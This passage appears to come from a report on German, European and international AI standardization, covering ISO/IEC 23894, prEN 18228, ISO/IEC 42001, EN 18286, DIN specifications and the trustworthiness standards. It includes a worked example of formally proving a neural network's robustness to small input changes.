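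### Europe adopts 23894 and writes its own standard

Europe adopted ISO/IEC 23894, as it had ISO/IEC 22989. The European edition, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, dates from 21 February 2024, and the German edition followed in July 2025.

DIN assigns the German edition of ISO/IEC 23894 to subgroup 02, which handles foundational standards and conformity, although SC 42's trustworthiness group, WG 3, wrote the text. DIN gives no reason, but one likely explanation is that subgroup 02 also handles the European projects on risk and quality management, so the same people can compare the texts. The subgroup had no part in drafting the standard because DIN set it up only in 2024.

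Meanwhile, JTC 21 was drafting prEN 18228, a separate European standard for the AI Act. The draft sets requirements for providers and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. It takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51 and its definition of an AI system from the Act, not from ISO/IEC 22989.

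The draft defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Interference doesn't require a measurable loss, so a hiring tool could harm a woman by discriminating against her even if she soon found a better job elsewhere. The draft also notes that people can be vulnerable when their livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions, which applies to many job seekers.

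The logistics company would count as a provider because it built the tool for its own use. It would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, as it did with its 80% rule, but the draft does not prescribe what level is acceptable. It would also have to test the tool, judge the risk that remained after treatment and keep collecting information once the tool was in use. The process resembles the one in 23894, and the draft has an annex on ISO 31000, which fits Deussen's conjecture. However, the company could no longer trade harm to applicants against its own costs in the same way.

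The draft went to enquiry in May 2026, almost fifteen months after its due date. DIN published it in German and English in September and accepted comments until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Subgroup 02 is also responsible for it.

### The same split in management systems

The same thing happened with management systems, even though the international standard does contain requirements. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, specifies how an organisation should set up, run and improve its management of AI. It has 38 controls under nine objectives and calls for an assessment of a system's impact on people where that impact could be high. Deussen's other standard, 42005, explains how to do this assessment.

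But *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that 42001 governs an organisation's processes, not whether a particular product may be sold. Under the standard, what counts as high risk depends on the organisation's circumstances, its contracts or the law. A software company could therefore hold a 42001 certificate and still sell a hiring tool that does not comply with the AI Act.

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to fill this gap. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets out a quality management system for providers of AI systems and supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments and failed its first enquiry in January 2026, because too few countries voted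 in favour and they represented too small a share of the population. The newsletter does not give the votes of individual countries, so Germany's is unknown.

CEN and CENELEC approved a revised text in June. The Commission's decision listing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The text was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. StandICT.eu, a European project that supports standards experts, lists Christian Grafenauer, a German, as a convenor in connection with EN 18286.

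JTC 21 began adopting 42001 in September 2025, and the text was out for enquiry until February 2026. ETUC notes, however, that 42001 is not meant to become a harmonised standard under the Act. Companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe and also want a certificate their customers elsewhere recognise may therefore use both standards.

### Adopt or write anew?

DIN's information technology committee, which includes the joint committee, gives international standards the highest priority and supports European projects only where someone can show a specific European need. This policy is not specific to AI, and DIN's 2025 annual report repeats it without applying it to 23894 or prEN 18228.

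The policy appeals to exporters, who would rather follow one standard than two, and it saves drafting time. The JRC, despite its criticisms, accepted that Europe could use international work where it fitted. An example is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging what AI systems do. SC 42 led the drafting, Europe voted in parallel, and the standard may support the Act's record-keeping rules if the Commission approves.

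For risk management, though, the Act seems to create the European need that DIN asks for. Every step of 23894 depends on its definition of risk, so JTC 21 could hardly have fixed the mismatch by adding a short annex.

Writing new standards has taken much longer than planned. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and at first wanted them by April 2025. In 2024, the JRC was already reporting that disputes over the scope of new projects were causing delays. DIN also blamed difficulty reaching consensus when it reported that the AI standards would miss the Commission's deadline.

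In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group can agree faster, but it also means fewer people take part. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

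By then the EU had changed the law. *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists the delayed standards as one reason why complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. The obligations for hiring tools and similar high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

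EN 18228, the risk standard, is planned for publication on 30 March 2027, eight months before the obligations apply. EN 18286 took about four months to get from approval to the Official Journal. If EN 18228 takes as long after publication, providers will have roughly four months left to use it.

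## Trustworthiness standards: robustness, bias, transparency and safety

WG 3, SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, developed ISO/IEC 23894 and had ten German members in 2019. ISO/IEC 22989 defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Because those expectations range from a factory camera working in poor light to a hiring tool treating women and men alike, WG 3 covers robustness, bias, transparency and other properties in separate documents.

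Its overview, TR 24028, surveys these properties along with typical threats and ways to counter them. The report's scope excludes setting levels of trustworthiness, according to iTeh's catalogue of the committee's publications, *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, so nobody can use it to grade a product. The table shows the stage the main projects had reached by mid-2026, according to ISO.

| Document | Subject | Status in mid-2026 |
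|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | Overview of trustworthiness | Published 2020 |
| TR 24027 | Bias and how to measure it | Published 2021 |
| TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Published 2024 |
| TR 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks: overview | Published 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness: formal methods | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness: statistical methods | Enquiry vote closed |
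| TS 6254 | Explainability | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Transparency | Published 2025 |
| TS 8200 | Controllability | Published 2024 |
| TS 22443 | Societal and ethical concerns | Final draft registered for approval |
| TS 25571 | Template for documenting ethical issues | Committee draft out for comment |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft registered for approval |

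A technical report (TR) only provides information. A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, but DIN classes it as a document that needs less consensus than a full standard. Only three of the twelve documents are full international standards or are due to become full international standards.

None of the twelve appears to have a publicly documented German editor or proposer. DIN project entries such as *Testing of AI*, on TS 42119-3, list the German subgroup (04 in this case) and a contact person, but not the editor or the country that proposed the work.

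### Bias, transparency and control

TR 24027 describes ways to measure bias, such as comparing how many women and men reach the top 200 in the hiring example from the previous section. TS 12791 describes ways to treat bias, such as retraining the hiring tool to ignore career gaps. TS 12791 covers only machine learning that sorts cases into classes or predicts a number, so it would not help with a chatbot that writes rude rejection letters to women.

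ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that different people may need about an AI system. With a hiring tool, for example, an auditor might ask where the training data came from, and a recruiter might ask what the tool is for. ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers explaining a system's behaviour and results, such as why one applicant scored 61 and another 74, which a company could be unable to do even if it published a great deal about its tool.

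TS 8200 covers control over automated systems, including how control passes from machine to person and the time and other resources this takes. The transfer matters more in a vehicle than in a personnel office. If a driver needs eight seconds to take over and the car gives four seconds' warning, the car is not controllable even with a driver on board.

Some of these texts have also become German documents through European standardization. DIN's *Transparenz-Taxonomie von KI-Systemen* (July 2026) is the German edition of 12792, and DIN also lists a German adoption of TS 12791.

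### Proving that a small change cannot alter the result

A change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice can change a neural network's answer. Testers can try thousands of these changes, but not all of them. Formal methods use mathematics to cover every change within a chosen range, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to select, apply and manage these methods.

Suppose the camera that inspects metal brackets had only one neuron, which receives the brightness of two spots on a scale from 0 to 1. The neuron calculates:

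2 × first reading − second reading − 0.1

If the result is negative, the neuron passes on 0. The system rejects the bracket when the output is above 0.5. For one faulty bracket, readings of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.8, so the system rejects it.

Now suppose that changes in the factory's lighting can shift each reading by up to 0.05. The first reading then lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and the second between 0.25 and 0.35. The output is lowest when the first reading is as low as possible and the second as high as possible, because the neuron subtracts the second:

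- lowest output: 2 × 0.55 − 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.65
- highest output: 2 × 0.65 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.95

Two calculations cover infinitely many combinations of readings and show that every possible output is above 0.5, so no shift of this size can get the bracket accepted. For a shift of size *d*, the lowest output is 0.8 − 3*d*, so the proof works for any shift smaller than 0.1. With a shift of 0.12, the readings could be 0.48 and 0.42, and the output would fall to 0.44, so the faulty bracket would be accepted.

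In a larger network, the bounds for one layer of neurons become the inputs for the next, and they tend to become too wide. Suppose two neurons always produce the same value, between 0.65 and 0.95, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a simple calculation treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −0.3 to 0.3. The method can therefore fail to prove that a network is robust when it is. More exact methods check the on and off cases of each neuron separately, but 30 neurons already have about a billion combinations.

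A successful proof applies to only one photograph and one kind of change, so a proof about lighting does not cover a dirty lens. It also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the camera classifies a good bracket as faulty, the proof shows only that it will keep doing so when the light changes a little.

The third part of the series covers statistical methods, which work with samples. If 1,000 random changes to an input leave the system's answer the same, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such changes would alter it. That may be good enough for random disturbances such as flickering lights, but an attacker would deliberately search for any changes that do alter the answer.

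### DIN's own specification on robustness

DIN published a specification on robustness, DIN SPEC 92001-2, in December 2020, more than two and a half years before 24029-2. According to DIN's *Robust AI*, the specification contains 53 technical requirements, sorted by priority. They cover deliberate attacks and natural disturbances, such as noise in a camera image.

The German document mainly covers what an organisation should do. The factory would first set its criteria, then consider who might want to fool the camera (perhaps a supplier paid for each accepted bracket) and what a missed crack could cause. It would then test the system and reduce the risks it found. A proof of the kind described in 24029-2 could support the testing step, but DIN describes that step as an empirical evaluation, so the two documents overlap less than their titles suggest.

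The company neurocat initiated the specification, and twenty organisations, including Bosch, Microsoft's German subsidiary, TÜV Süd and several universities, took 18 months to write it. There seems to be no public record of DIN offering it to SC 42. A German expert may still have brought parts of it into WG 3, whose working papers are not public.

### How a DIN SPEC could become an international proposal

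A group of interested organisations writes a DIN SPEC of this kind. They do not have to reach consensus, though DIN checks that the text does not conflict with existing standards. The result is not a German standard and does not express the joint committee's position. The process starts with a business plan, and for a project on the energy efficiency of AI, DIN (2025) gave people about four weeks to comment on the plan or apply to join the group. For a standard, DIN publishes the draft and the public normally has four months to object.

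This is why a DIN SPEC can be ready within months. It also means that people outside the group, including members of the joint committee, may disagree with the specification. *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for workplace AI, notes that these specifications can serve as a basis for later standards.

To take a German document to SC 42, DIN would submit an outline or a draft as a proposal, with the joint committee's backing. If the other countries accepted the proposal, the working group could still rewrite every sentence. This route would suit the policy of DIN's information technology committee, which does national standards work mainly to prepare international proposals.

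Six German documents deal with subjects that SC 42 or JTC 21 has also taken up.

| German document | Subject | Similar international or European work |
|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 92001-1 | Quality model for AI | ISO/IEC 25059 |
| DIN SPEC 92001-2 | Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029 series |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 | Explainability | TS 6254 |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Uncertainty in machine learning | TS 25223 |
| DIN/TS 92004 | Risk scheme for the life cycle | ISO/IEC 23894, prEN 18228 |
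| VDE SPEC 90012 | Describing trustworthiness | prEN 18229 |

There is no public record that any of the six was offered to SC 42. DIN/TS 92004 is the closest to the joint committee, because Höhndorf placed it under the committee's subgroup on AI quality and test methods in 2023.

DIN SPEC 92005 is the most likely to have become an international project. It covers how to measure the uncertainty of a system's answers. If the bracket camera gives each of 100 brackets a 70% chance of being faulty, about 70 of them should be. In a StandICT.eu forum post titled *DIN SPEC 92005 Artificial Intelligence*, Höhndorf expected it to appear in September 2023. Another user suggested that a national body propose it to JTC 21.

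In August 2024 SC 42 registered TS 25223 on the same subject. DIN's *Use standards* describes the German specification as general guidance and requirements "for the development and use of methods for quantifying uncertainty". The scope given in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 25223*, from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), is almost the same but covers AI systems in general, not only machine learning. The similar wording makes a German origin likely, but neither text mentions one.

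### The German Roadmap

DIN and DKE also tried to plan which standards Germany should push for. The second edition of their *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the economics ministry commissioned, involved more than 570 people. It covers nine subjects, from basic terms to medicine and mobility, and was meant to prompt standards projects in Germany and especially at the European and international levels.

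DIN later counted 122 needs for action, of which 85 were for standardization, 18 for research and 9 for lawmakers. The Roadmap's summary gives "more than 116" needs and six main recommendations. The totals probably differ because DIN added the six recommendations to the 116.

By April 2024, sixteen months after the Roadmap came out, some of the 85 standardization needs were finished, while others were under way, in preparation or untouched. DIN reported shares of 52%, 20%, 18% and 10% for these four statuses, but the text of its summary does not match each share to a status. The finished share was therefore between 10% and 52%, or roughly 9 to 44 needs.

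Progress on the Roadmap is also weak evidence of German influence. DIN lists TR 5469, SC 42's report on functional safety, among the measures that carry out one of the six recommendations. But the report was already a committee draft in May 2023, five months after the Roadmap appeared, so work on it probably began before the recommendation was made.

### Functional safety belongs to other German committees

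Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a robot arm when a hand comes too close. TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers three ways AI can be involved: a neural network might recognise the hand, AI might steer the arm while a conventional light barrier cuts the power, or engineers might use AI to develop the safety equipment.

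The successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. All three had been through a committee draft vote by mid-2026. According to BSI, SC 42 is writing TS 22440 with IEC SC 65A, the subcommittee for functional safety in industry.

In Germany, work on functional safety and AI has moved away from the joint committee. TR 5469 was on WG 3's list in 2023 and so fell to the joint committee. Its successor belongs to a joint group at IEC, and DIN's *Functional Safety and AI systems* lists that group's German mirror as DKE/K 931, a committee for system aspects of automation. DIN's annual report assigns SC 42's JWG 4, which is probably the same international group, to another DKE body, AK 914.0.11. It is unclear how the two German bodies share the work.

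Suppose the joint committee wanted to let a neural network stop the robot arm if the manufacturer could prove the network's robustness, while the automation engineers wanted a conventional light barrier in every case. The joint committee could argue its side when the German committees consulted each other, but it could not settle Germany's comment alone. The same applies to TS 25223, which JWG 4 is also responsible for. DIN's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* lists a contact at DKE's address in Offenbach. If the project did grow out of DIN SPEC 92005, it did so in a group that the joint committee's own subgroups do not mirror.

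### The European trustworthiness drafts

The joint committee has a more direct role in prEN 18229, the European trustworthiness framework, because JTC 21 writes it and subgroup 04 is responsible for it in Germany. The framework may also draw on a German document, VDE SPEC 90012, published in 2022. That document has "AI trustworthiness characterisation" in its title, and a year later Höhndorf listed a JTC 21 project with almost the same name. The project probably became prEN 18229, but the similar titles do not show whether JTC 21 used the German text.

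Part 3 of prEN 18229 covers human oversight, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. JTC 21 started Part 3 as a separate project in May 2026, and the draft came out in September, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). SC 42's own standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, had reached the final draft stage by mid-2026 but offers only guidance. The European draft also contains requirements, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

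Part 2, on accuracy and robustness, began in May 2025. It has to address how much disturbance a system should withstand, which a proof method cannot determine. The bracket camera could tolerate any shift in brightness below 0.1, but someone still has to decide whether that is enough, and the right figure for brackets would mean little for X-ray images. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a standard with general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields and uses.
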